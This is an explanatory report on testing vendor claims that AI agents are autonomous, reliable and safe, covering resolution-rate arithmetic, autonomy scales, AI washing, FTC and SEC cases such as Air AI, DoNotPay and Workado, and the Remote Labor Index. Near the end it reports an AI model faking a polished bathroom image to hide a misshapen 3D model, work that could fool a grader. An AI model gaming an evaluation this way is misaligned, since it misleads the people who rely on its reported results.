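# Checking vendor claims that AI agents are autonomous, reliable, self-improving and safe

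## What vendors claim about agents and what it takes to test a claim

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and by itself it produces only text. The scaffold is the software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions.

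Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service, and a customer writes that a parcel never came. The scaffold passes the message to the model along with the shop's rules and a list of tools, such as an order lookup and a refund function. The model outputs a request to look up the order, the scaffold runs the lookup and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model issues a refund, sends the customer a question or passes the case to staff. A plain chatbot would have stopped at a written reply, and older automation would have followed a fixed script. A setting in the scaffold determines whether a refund above $50 needs a manager's approval, so two companies can build very different agents on the same model.

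*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) catalogued 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Vendors have not agreed on what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI emphasizes independence from the user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over the steps. A product that needs a person's approval for every step therefore fits Anthropic's definition well but barely fits OpenAI's.

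### Four promises and the claims inside them

Vendors promise that agents are autonomous, reliable, self-improving and safe. Each word covers several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Autonomy is how much of a task the agent handles, and which decisions it makes, without a person stepping in. A vendor that calls its agent autonomous may mean that nobody approves the agent's steps. Amazon Ads' *Agentic AI* describes systems that manage bids and creative work "without waiting for human approval on every tactical decision", which could still mean that people approve some decisions. *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Klaviyo, which also sells "agentic" marketing software, includes human sign-off in its definition.

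Or the seller may mean that nobody corrects the agent's results. At an event in May 2025, Intercom told customers that a conversation would not count as resolved by Fin, its customer-service agent, if a staff member replied after Fin did. When a customer posting as bosbeest (2025) raised this on the company's forum, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom withdrew the statement and said that a conversation counts as long as the customer gets an answer and does not ask for more help, even if a staff member replies later.

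A third meaning is that the product does not rely on hidden human labour. A buyer may not be able to tell a remote worker from a model on screen, so this claim can be checked only against records of who did the work. This matters to anyone who buys an agent to replace staff, as Air AI's advertising invited businesses to do.

Two measures help distinguish these meanings. The intervention rate is the share of tasks or steps in which a person corrects, approves or takes over the agent's work. The task success rate is the share of attempted tasks that meet a stated standard of completion. An agent can have an intervention rate of zero and still fail most of its tasks.

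Reliability covers how consistently an agent behaves across repeated runs and under changed conditions, how well it predicts its own failures, and how bad those failures are. Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, measures consistency across runs but not the damage from a failure.

"Self-improving" is even vaguer. Amazon Ads writes that agentic marketing systems "continuously learn from outcomes and refine their strategies". That could describe a model that the vendor retrains, an agent that stores notes on past cases, or software that moves money towards the adverts that sell best. Software can move money this way without the agent getting any better at its job.

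A seller who calls an agent safe may mean that the model refuses harmful requests, that the agent stays within its permissions, or that it does not follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Tests of the model alone mainly measure refusals. The damage an agent can do depends on its access. For example, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, treat the same product as a different risk when it has read-only credentials in a closed test environment than when it has credentials for live systems.

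### A scale of autonomy, and its gaps

Engineers have long graded automation by levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment to the SAE levels for self-driving cars, and then adopts a five-level scale for AI agents from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and name each level after the user's role. Their running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

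| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches or code |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for passwords, sign-offs and obstacles |
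| L5 | Observer | The user can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The model and the tools are the same in all five rows. This illustrates the main argument of Feng and colleagues, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make a weak agent fully autonomous by removing every point at which it would consult someone. A vendor who advertises "level 5" has described the agent's design but has given no evidence about the quality of its reports.

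To connect the two, they propose an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark, runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and then adds help one level at a time until the agent reaches the mark. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level. This result can differ from the level the agent was designed for, which is what their definition describes. The difference is useful to a buyer because, if an agent built for L5 passes only with L3 help, the buyer's staff will have to provide that help.

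The scale leaves out several things a buyer needs to know. It covers only the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the request, so a product that depends on hidden workers employed by the vendor could still rank at L5. Few products fit a single level as a whole. Staufer and colleagues found chat products that range from L1 in ordinary conversation to L5 in a "deep research" mode, and business platforms where people configure an agent at L1 or L2 and it then runs at L3 to L5. The level also depends on how large a task the tester picks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) gives the example of a system that may fully automate a small programming exercise but only assist with preparing a lecture on algorithms.

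Hsu and colleagues, in a working draft for banks and their supervisors, therefore make the autonomy level one part of a larger statement. They write the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the domain in which the agent may work, A⁺ and A⁻ the kinds of action that it may and may not take, and C the controls that contain it. Each part can turn out false. The claim about the tier fails if approval logs show staff accepting everything by reflex. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow more than the list does, and the claim about controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

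### Turning a slogan into a claim that can fail

Vagueness protects sellers less in claims about agents than in other claims about AI. Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026), a law firm's memo on what companies tell investors, warns that inflated statements about agents' autonomy and business impact "are more easily testable" than older AI claims. For example, a tester can check whether an agent closed a ticket, but someone has to define the terms of the claim first.

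Suppose a vendor advertises an agent that "resolves 90% of tickets autonomously", where a ticket is one customer's request for help. This claim and the figures that follow are invented. In one month the buyer receives 1,000 tickets. The agent passes 400 to staff and resolves 540 of the remaining 600.

- Out of the tickets that the agent did not hand over: 540 ÷ 600 = 90%
- Out of all tickets received: 540 ÷ 1,000 = 54%

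Both sums are correct. A buyer who read "90% of tickets" as 90% of the inbox would plan for staff to handle 100 tickets but find 460 waiting.

In Intercom's *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher explains how the company changed its definition of resolution rate in the summer of 2026, using a worked example of 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750 of them, had the opportunity to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The resolution rate was 250 ÷ 750, or 33%, under the old definition and is 250 ÷ 500, or 50%, under the new one. Fin resolved 25% of all conversations in both cases. Intercom has a fair reason for the change, since an agent cannot resolve a conversation that the buyer's own rules send to staff, and it published both versions. Still, a manager who compared a June chart with an August one could see the rate rise by 17 points even though Fin had resolved no more conversations.

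The denominator also doesn't show which tickets the agent kept. If the rules send billing disputes to staff, the remaining 600 may be mostly questions about opening hours, and the 90% would not apply to a buyer whose customers mostly dispute bills.

Someone also has to judge whether a ticket is resolved. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* lists two kinds of resolution: confirmed, when the customer writes something like "that helped", and assumed, when the customer neither complains nor asks for a person. Assumed resolutions therefore include customers who gave up as well as those who were satisfied. Intercom, the company behind Fin, has a stricter definition in *Autonomous Resolution*, which requires that the agent complete the request without human intervention and that it "confirms" the resolution with the customer. Zendesk, a competitor, counts a resolution by its conversation bots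 after 72 hours of inactivity, provided that an AI check finds the bot's response relevant. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* concedes that the definition "varies wildly" across the market. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67% in March 2026, but buyers cannot compare that figure with a rival's because the definitions differ. The same post announced that Intercom would start to charge for "outcomes", which include cases that Fin prepares and then hands to staff as planned, so a vendor's count of paid outcomes does not show how much work was done without people.

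Some customers come back after their tickets are marked resolved. Fin's reports include a recontact rate, the share of all conversations in a period that a customer started within 24, 48 or 72 hours of an earlier resolution. A forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that Intercom's correction for reopened conversations misses a customer who gives up on the chat and telephones three days later. If 54 of the 540 customers in the invented example do that, the agent has resolved 486 tickets, which is 81% of those it kept and 49% of those received.

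The claim also needs to state which version of the agent it covers and over what period. Hsu and colleagues identify the deployment: the model and its version, the scaffold and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the person accountable, and the time when all this was in force. If a vendor replaces the model halfway through the month, the test result is an average across two agents.

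The last consideration is the cost of failure. The agent in the example mishandled 114 tickets: the 60 that it kept and never resolved and the 54 that came back. If each resolved ticket saves $5 of staff time, the month's saving is $2,430, and an average loss of about $21 per failure cancels it even before the buyer pays for the agent. The 90% figure is the same whether the failures are wrong answers about opening hours, which cost almost nothing, or wrong refunds to fraudsters, which may cost hundreds of dollars each.

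With enough detail for a buyer to check every part, the slogan might read: "In September 2026, version 4.2 received all 1,000 of the shop's email tickets and had permission to refund up to $50. It resolved 486, passed 400 to staff and failed on 114, at a cost of $1,900. A ticket counts as resolved if a reviewer outside the vendor found the answer correct, no employee changed it, and the customer did not contact the shop again through any channel within 14 days."

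### AI washing, agent washing and Gartner's numbers

AI washing means overstating how much AI a product or company uses, or what that AI can do. The term dates back to at least 2017, when the research firm Gartner compared the practice to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their products' environmental benefits. At the time, more than 1,000 vendors said their products used AI, according to Axios' *Many firms are "AI washing" claims of intelligent products*, and Gartner thought many of them applied the label "a little too indiscriminately".

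Agent washing, the newer variety, is the selling of chatbots, scripts or older automation as AI agents. Gartner (2025) described it in a June 2025 press release and estimated that "only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real", a figure that has been widely repeated. The release contains no list of the 130, no criteria for a real vendor and no explanation of how they were counted. It refers Gartner's clients to a separate report on choosing use cases. Retellings have made the figure sound firmer than it is. ITPro's *‘Agent washing’ is here* reported 130 products instead of 130 vendors, and Marr (2025), in *What Is AI Agent Washing And Why Is It A Risk*, wrote of thousands of products "tested", although the release mentions no tests.

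A count of agents is easier to dispute when its criteria are published. Staufer and colleagues required, among other things, that an agent reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and be able to change files or records. They screened 95 candidates and kept 30, and an outsider can dispute the decision on any of the 95. The 30 are not a rival estimate of the market's size, because Staufer and colleagues also left out specialised and little-used products.

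Gartner's estimate is also almost eighteen months old. In the same release, Gartner attributed the weakness of agent products to "current models", which much stronger models have since replaced. A better model can turn a weak product into a working agent, and more sellers may have adopted the label in the meantime, so the number of real vendors could now be well above 130, and their share of the market could have risen or fallen. Rijo found that the only market figures in a November 2026 essay on agentic marketing were Gartner's June 2025 estimates. Citing them as a description of today's market is the same kind of error as the marketing Gartner criticised.

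Relabelling is only one reason agents disappoint buyers. In a survey published that October, Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were piloting or using agents said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. These leaders could have been describing either relabelled chatbots or genuine agents that salespeople had oversold.

The firm's May 2026 warning about supply-chain planning software is more useful because it includes a standard. Gartner (2026) said that truly autonomous planning software generates the plans, selects the best one and executes it without human intervention. It said most products had not reached that point and mainly offered recommendations and easier queries. Gartner judged that vendors who claimed end-to-end autonomy before 2027 were overstating what was possible. The release names no product and reports no test, and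 it describes the technology as of May. But a buyer can still check the three conditions in a demonstration, including whether a person has to approve the plan.

### Who can see what

Different parties hold the facts needed to complete a claim, and even the vendor lacks some of them. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent automation rate*, a help page on the share of all conversations that Fin resolves, notes that the company may not see a customer's full support volume. In that case, the reported share of all conversations equals the share of those that Fin handled, and the screen doesn't show the difference between 54% and 90%.

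Buyers have records of complaints, repairs and bills, and vendors have begun to show them more of what they count. In May 2026, Zendesk added a table of the individual tickets it counts as automated resolutions (Zendesk, 2026). Researchers depend largely on what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents they studied and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Regulators can demand internal records in an investigation, but Hsu and colleagues note that financial supervisors have little ability to compare agents across the firms they oversee.

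| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its own tickets, staff repairs, returning customers, costs, and the permissions it gave the agent | The vendor's staffing, unannounced model changes, results at other customers |
| Regulator | Public claims, and internal records once it demands them | Most deployments that it has not examined |
| Researcher | Public documents, and the behaviour of products open to outsiders | Internal tests, customers' logs and settings |
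| Vendor | Logs, versions, its own tests, and any human labour behind the product | Requests outside its system, later repairs elsewhere, what a failure cost the buyer |

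## What enforcement cases have uncovered

Investigators can compel a company to hand over emails, staffing records and test results, so an enforcement case can reveal facts that no buyer could have checked. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) what companies tell investors. *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), an alert from the law firm DLA Piper, counts thirteen AI-washing cases that the FTC filed between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so the FTC can protect companies that buy agents as well as consumers.

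### How the law tests a claim

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) sets out three elements that every deception case needs.

First, the seller must say, omit or do something that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was misled. It considers the whole advertisement, and accurate small print may not make up for a false headline.

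Second, the customer's reading must be reasonable. A baker who sells "Danish pastry" made in America is not liable just because a few people believe it comes from Denmark. If a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If reasonable customers could take the claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

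That rule matters for the invented vendor whose agent "resolves 90% of tickets autonomously" but resolves only 54% of all the tickets that arrive. If reasonable buyers would take the 90% to mean their whole inbox, the vendor cannot defend the claim by showing that the figure is correct for the tickets the agent kept. It could argue that experienced support managers know to ask which tickets the 90% covers, because the FTC judges a claim aimed at specialists by what specialists know.

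Third, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and information about a product's performance, safety or cost usually is too. A seller of agents will rarely avoid liability by arguing that a claim was immaterial, since "works without supervision" is often the reason to buy.

The FTC generally leaves alone puffery, exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. But a boast can count as a claim in context. The FTC rejected the puffery defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle" because the phrase, used alongside grossly exaggerated claims, would make buyers more likely to believe the antenna was better than others. "Your team's new favourite colleague" would probably pass as puffery, but "Requires zero management" is harder to excuse because a buyer can count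 the hours staff spend managing the product.

A seller can also break the law by making an objective claim about a product without already having evidence for it, even if the claim is true. This required evidence is called substantiation. The FTC (1984) reasoned that such a claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the seller must have at least that much. Otherwise, the amount required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

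A vendor must have evidence for a claim before making it. If a vendor advertises a 90% resolution rate in March without testing it, the vendor has broken the law, even if its first test, in May, finds 91%. The FTC may consider the May result when it decides whether to sue or how broad an order to seek.

Under the duty of substantiation, an investigator can ask an agent's seller for its evidence and check whether it supports the claim. Proving that the agent fails would be harder, because the investigator would need access to the product, a set of realistic tasks and someone to judge the results. Since 1984 the FTC has preferred to request evidence privately, so the public usually learns about it only if the FTC brings a case.

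### Air AI and the agent that needed "zero management"

Air AI, a company in Phoenix, Arizona, sold software that was supposed to replace telephone sales and customer-service staff. The FTC sued the company, five related companies and their three owners in August 2025. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the defendants had taken roughly $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses since February 2023. An "Air AI Access Card", a bundle of business coaching and software, cost $15,000 to $30,000. A licence to use and resell the telephone agent typically cost $25,000 to $100,000. Calls cost extra, by the minute.

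Air AI advertised that its agent could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes, had "infinite memory, perfect recall", and could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". In a marketing video slide comparing the agent with an average sales representative, the company claimed that the agent always performed consistently, kept learning without help and needed "zero management".

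The FTC alleged that some buyers of the Access Card never got the agent. For those who did, the agent often could not place outbound calls, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. Buyers also had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask.

One licence holder spent months building a test agent for a construction company. It was supposed to answer questions about a few floor plans and book follow-up meetings. It read aloud parts of the script meant only as instructions, hung up on people moments after they answered, and had trouble recording basic details. When a caller asked something the script didn't cover, it made up an answer. The licence holder decided he could not show it to the customer.

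The allegation about scripts illustrates a weakness in the intervention rate. If a buyer writes every answer in advance and nobody intervenes during the call, the rate is zero even though the buyer has done much of the work. Measuring autonomy therefore requires counting set-up hours as well as corrections.

The complaint gives little evidence about the technology, though. It contains no count of calls and no success rate. The FTC wrote that the agent "often" failed at basic functions, which could mean one call in five or nine in ten. The FTC also quoted the claims about 5,000 applications and constant learning, but gave no evidence on how many applications the agent could operate or whether it learned anything. A reader can still conclude that some customers received a product far below its description.

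The legal charges also depended less on the agent than the company's advertising might suggest. The FTC brought four counts:

| Count | What the FTC said was false or missing |
|---|---|
| Deception under Section 5 | Promises of substantial earnings |
| Deception under Section 5 | Promises of refunds |
| Telemarketing rule | Performance of the products, together with refunds and earnings |
| Business opportunity rule | Required disclosures, together with earnings and refunds |

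Only one of the four concerns the agent's performance, and it also covers the other two subjects. The claims about money were extravagant and easier to disprove, and a court could find them, and the company's conduct over refunds, deceptive without hearing any evidence about the software. Air AI told prospective buyers that one new licence holder had generated $450,000 in 30 days, and that bringing in a single large business could pay $1 million a month. Its contracts for the Access Card promised a full refund to customers who did not earn back at least double the price within six months. In August 2024 one of the owners told several customers by email, in response to their refund requests, that the owners were "completely out of cash", but the company kept selling licences.

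The parties settled in March 2026. The proposed order included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $50,000 of it because the defendants could not pay. That $50,000 is about 0.26% of what the FTC said customers had lost. The order bans the operators from selling business opportunities, which here meant the licences to resell the agent. They may still sell software, including agents, if they describe it truthfully.

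Official summaries of the case need checking too. The FTC wrote in its press release that customers lost as much as $250,000 each, but the figure in the complaint is $100,000.

### Four more claims and the evidence behind them

The FTC based its performance allegations against Air AI on what happened to buyers, but its case against DoNotPay rested mainly on steps the company had never taken. DoNotPay sold a subscription to "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time for $36 every two months, and said it could produce "ironclad" demand letters and "perfectly valid legal documents". The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer, that its employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and that it had hired no lawyers to do so. It also alleged that the service ran partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT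 and that none of its components had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of American law.

Another allegation was that the company's website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as saying that the robot lawyer did work "astonishingly similar" to a human's, when the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could allegedly describe it only in a "short phrase", which the service turned into a half-page letter. The company also allegedly kept using the "robot lawyer" slogan after its chief executive promised California's bar regulator in January 2022 that it would stop.

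The FTC (2025) announced a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. The FTC's complaint mentions subscribers who said their documents were unfit for use, but it does not measure how many documents were defective. The case is strong evidence that the company had no proof for its claims, but weaker evidence about how bad the product was.

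Workado had test results, but they were for a different task. It sold a detector of AI-written text, not an agent, mostly to marketers and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% figure from the students' published tests on academic text. The same results included tests on other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

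The same mistake is easy to make with agents. A vendor can quote a high score on a test of short programming exercises to a buyer who wants help with insurance claims. Even an accurate score may be little evidence of how well the agent would handle those claims.

The FTC misdescribed one of its own figures when it announced the case. The detector caught 53.2% of AI-written passages, but the press release gave 53% as its accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said that it "did no better than a coin toss". Overall accuracy also depends on how the detector treats human writing. If the 53.2% and the overall accuracy of 74.5% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages, the detector judged about 96% of the human passages correctly (the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%), whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right. Workado's claim was still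 badly inflated, and the detector missed nearly half of the AI text, but it was not guessing at random.

Workado paid nothing, but the order, which became final in August 2025, requires it to hold competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. The FTC's official summary of the terms, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), also lists an unusual requirement that the company post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making such a claim.

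Growth Cave's claims were closer to those made for AI agents. The company sold programmes for starting online businesses, mainly by selling courses, and advertised that the AI in its GrowthBox program would automate "nearly 100%" of the work of creating and running a course. The FTC alleged that users had to upload their advertisements, set appointments and type in the messages to customers themselves, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). A buyer can check a claim like this without statistics by listing the steps of the job and marking whether software or a person does each one.

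The Growth Cave case, like the Air AI case, was mainly about promises of income. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges about $50 million in harm and prices of $3,500 to $50,000. Growth Cave advertised "automated income" from courses and told viewers on one slide that it was "literally IMPOSSIBLE to fail". The January 2026 settlement bars the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase profits, effectiveness or efficiency. DLA Piper reads this as covering both products with no AI and products whose AI doesn't deliver the promised benefit.

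CMG Media Corporation, the broadcaster known as Cox Media Group, sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which it said used AI to pick out likely customers from conversations near their phones and televisions. The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that the service used no voice data. It alleged that CMG was instead reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and that only a fraction of the people on them lived near the advertiser. Records of where the data came from were enough to settle the matter without an accuracy test.

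CMG had bought the service from a smaller firm, MindSift, and sold it under its own name. According to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026), CMG said its team had relied on the vendor's marketing materials. CMG still agreed to pay $880,000 without admitting wrongdoing. MindSift and a related firm agreed to pay $25,000 each. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand could face the same problem, because a supplier's claim becomes the company's own when the company repeats it to customers.

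### Human labour behind claimed automation

Companies also make claims about AI to investors. The law protects investors from false statements that a reasonable investor would consider important. Cases over such statements have produced the clearest examples of hidden human work, because investigators could compare what executives told investors with the companies' own records.

The SEC's first AI-washing settlements, in March 2024, involved two small investment advisers. Delphia had said it used client data in machine-learning models that guided its investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found to be false. The firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Both cases concerned whether the AI existed or did what the firm described, so the findings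 provide little evidence of how well an AI adviser would perform.

Presto Automation sold a product much closer to an agent, a system called Presto Voice that took spoken orders at restaurant drive-throughs. The company told investors that Presto Voice eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025, the SEC found that the vast majority of orders taken through Presto's own version of the system had needed human intervention. Presto had also failed to disclose that, for a time, all the units in use ran on another company's speech technology. The SEC imposed no civil penalty. CFO Dive groups the action with the FTC's cases as part of a wider move against exaggerated AI claims.

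Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping site without human intervention, except in unusual cases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. According to the indictment, the app completed effectively no purchases automatically, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand.

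A buyer testing an app like that from the outside might have been impressed. Orders went through without the user having to step in, so the task success rate could have been high. The hidden staff would even have improved the result, since people can handle odd checkout pages that software can't. Records that could expose the deception include payrolls, contracts with outsourcing firms, and logs showing whether software or a person took each action.

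A vendor can use human help without deceiving anyone. A restaurant may be happy with a system that passes difficult orders to a remote worker, provided that it knows about the worker and the price reflects the cost. But if the vendor presents those orders as automated, it misleads investors and buyers, who then expect costs to fall as the business grows, even though every additional batch of orders needs more paid hours.

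### How much a settled case proves

Nearly all of the evidence above comes from one side. The FTC issues an administrative complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, which is a much lower standard than proof at trial. The indictment in the Nate case is also an accusation. Like CMG, DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. A company may settle because the allegations are true, because a trial would cost more than the settlement, or because it has run out of money.

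Some allegations in a complaint are more certain than others. The FTC attached captured web pages to its complaints against DoNotPay and Workado, so there is little doubt about what those companies advertised. Anyone could compare Workado's 98.3% with the students' published results. The allegation that DoNotPay never tested its service is harder for an outsider to verify, but the FTC was in a position to ask for the tests. Statements that a product "often" failed deserve the most caution, because the reader doesn't know how the FTC chose the customers or how many were satisfied.

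The cases also come late:

| Company | Marketing under way by | FTC brings or announces case | Settlement approved or announced | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Cave | 2021 | February 2025 | January 2026 | Limits on claims about AI and profits |
| DoNotPay | January 2022 | September 2024 | January 2025 | $193,000; evidence required for lawyer claims |
| Workado | November 2022 | April 2025 | August 2025 | No payment; evidence required and posted |
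| Air AI | February 2023 | August 2025 | March 2026 | $50,000 paid; ban on selling business opportunities |
| CMG | 2023 | May 2026 | August 2026 | $880,000; 20-year order |

The FTC acted roughly two and a half to four years after the marketing began. Workado had dropped the disputed claim from its website by the end of June 2024, ten months before the FTC announced its case. By the end of 2024, at least four buyers of Air AI's products or other private plaintiffs had already sued, and the company's owners had told customers that the money was gone.

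Because of the delay, the cases also describe older technology. Air AI sold its telephone agent from 2023, when the underlying models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so its reported trouble with email addresses is weak evidence about a telephone agent on sale today. The methods of deception stay relevant for longer, because a seller can cite a score from an easier task or conceal that people are doing the work, however good the best models become.

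These cases also provide no basis for estimating how common false claims are. There were thirteen FTC cases in about two and a half years, many of which did not involve agents, whereas Gartner estimated that thousands of vendors were selling agentic AI in 2025. The FTC chooses which companies to pursue, and those that promise buyers a fortune attract complaints. Several targets were small firms, although CMG is a large broadcaster. If a vendor has no enforcement record, its advertising may be honest, or the FTC may never have examined it.

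The size of a payment is a poor guide to how false the claims were, because it depends on the law the FTC uses and on how much money the defendant has left. In a case brought only under the FTC Act, as CMG's was, DLA Piper notes that the agency has a limited path to money without a settlement. It must first win a final order in an administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court, which gives a company that can afford lawyers some bargaining power. The FTC accused Air AI of breaking specific rules that offer a more direct route to money, but the owners can pay only $50,000 of the $18 million judgment.

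### Honest sellers and the burden of proof

Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, argues that enforcement helps honest companies. When he announced the Workado case, he said that misleading claims make it harder for "legitimate providers of AI-related products to reach consumers". For example, a competitor that used the same free model as Workado and truthfully advertised 74.5% accuracy would have looked much worse than Workado, which advertised 98.3%. Customers would have had no easy way to learn that the products were equally good. The argument is plausible, but the FTC has given no figures for how many sales honest sellers lose or how much its cases help them.

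The opposite worry is that enforcement will discourage companies from building useful products. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), who now chairs the FTC, supported the action against DoNotPay because it held an AI company to the same standards of honesty as any other business. He added that Congress had given the FTC no power to regulate AI as such. He also would not want lawyers' monopoly on legal practice to block a system that gave accurate legal advice, or a less capable one that was honestly advertised.

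The FTC has since moved toward Ferguson's position. He dissented in 2024 when it brought a case against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, on the theory that the company gave its users the means to deceive others. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review earlier orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. That December the agency reopened the Rytr settlement and cancelled the order. As DLA Piper explains, the FTC kept a narrower version of the theory for firms that supply deceptive marketing material to other sellers, and used it against the two firms behind CMG's service.

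After this change, companies that make general-purpose agents face less risk of liability merely because a customer could use the agent to deceive someone. They have no new freedom to exaggerate what the agent can do. DLA Piper found that the FTC used nearly identical wording about AI and profits in orders from both administrations' cases, and Ferguson himself said in December 2025 that AI companies' claims were "not infrequently" and "wildly" inaccurate.

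Substantiating claims costs more for agents than for many products, because a vendor may replace the model, tools or instructions every few weeks, and a test of the old version may not support a claim about the new one. Workado's order requires evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and a small company might struggle to repeat a large trial after every update. The 1984 policy makes some allowance for this by including the cost of producing evidence among the factors that determine how much a seller needs. A vendor can also make a narrower claim that states which version was tested and when.

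In the cases so far, the companies could have checked their claims without much effort or expense. Workado could have read the less flattering results that the students had published alongside the good ones. CMG could have asked its supplier for proof that any voice data existed. DoNotPay, which advertised a replacement for lawyers, would have had to pay lawyers to review a sample of its documents, a real expense but a modest one for a company making that claim.

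## Tests of whole tasks, and when their scores mislead

Like Workado's 98.3%, an agent's score measures performance only on the test that produced it. Most scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. To interpret a score, a buyer needs to know where the tasks came from, what instructions and tools the agent received, who graded the results, and how well a person does the same work.

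The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work, includes a bathroom redesign that a professional completed. The agent gets a written brief, a scanned plan from the land registry, site photos and measurements. It works on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, and must produce a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic images of the new bathroom. People then compare its files with the professional's.

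The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking image of the bathroom. The 3D model that the image should have shown was untextured and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the image might have accepted it.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built the index with the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The team collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The professional who did each job reported how long it took and what it cost. The median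 project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

The index excludes work that requires talking to a client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It therefore provides little evidence about customer-service agents.

Three evaluators separately compare the agent's files with the professional's and choose one of three ratings:

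- 1: the work is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it
- 2: the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it
- 3: the same as 2, and the overall quality is higher than the professional's

A majority vote decides each project's rating. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3, so there is no partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy its checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

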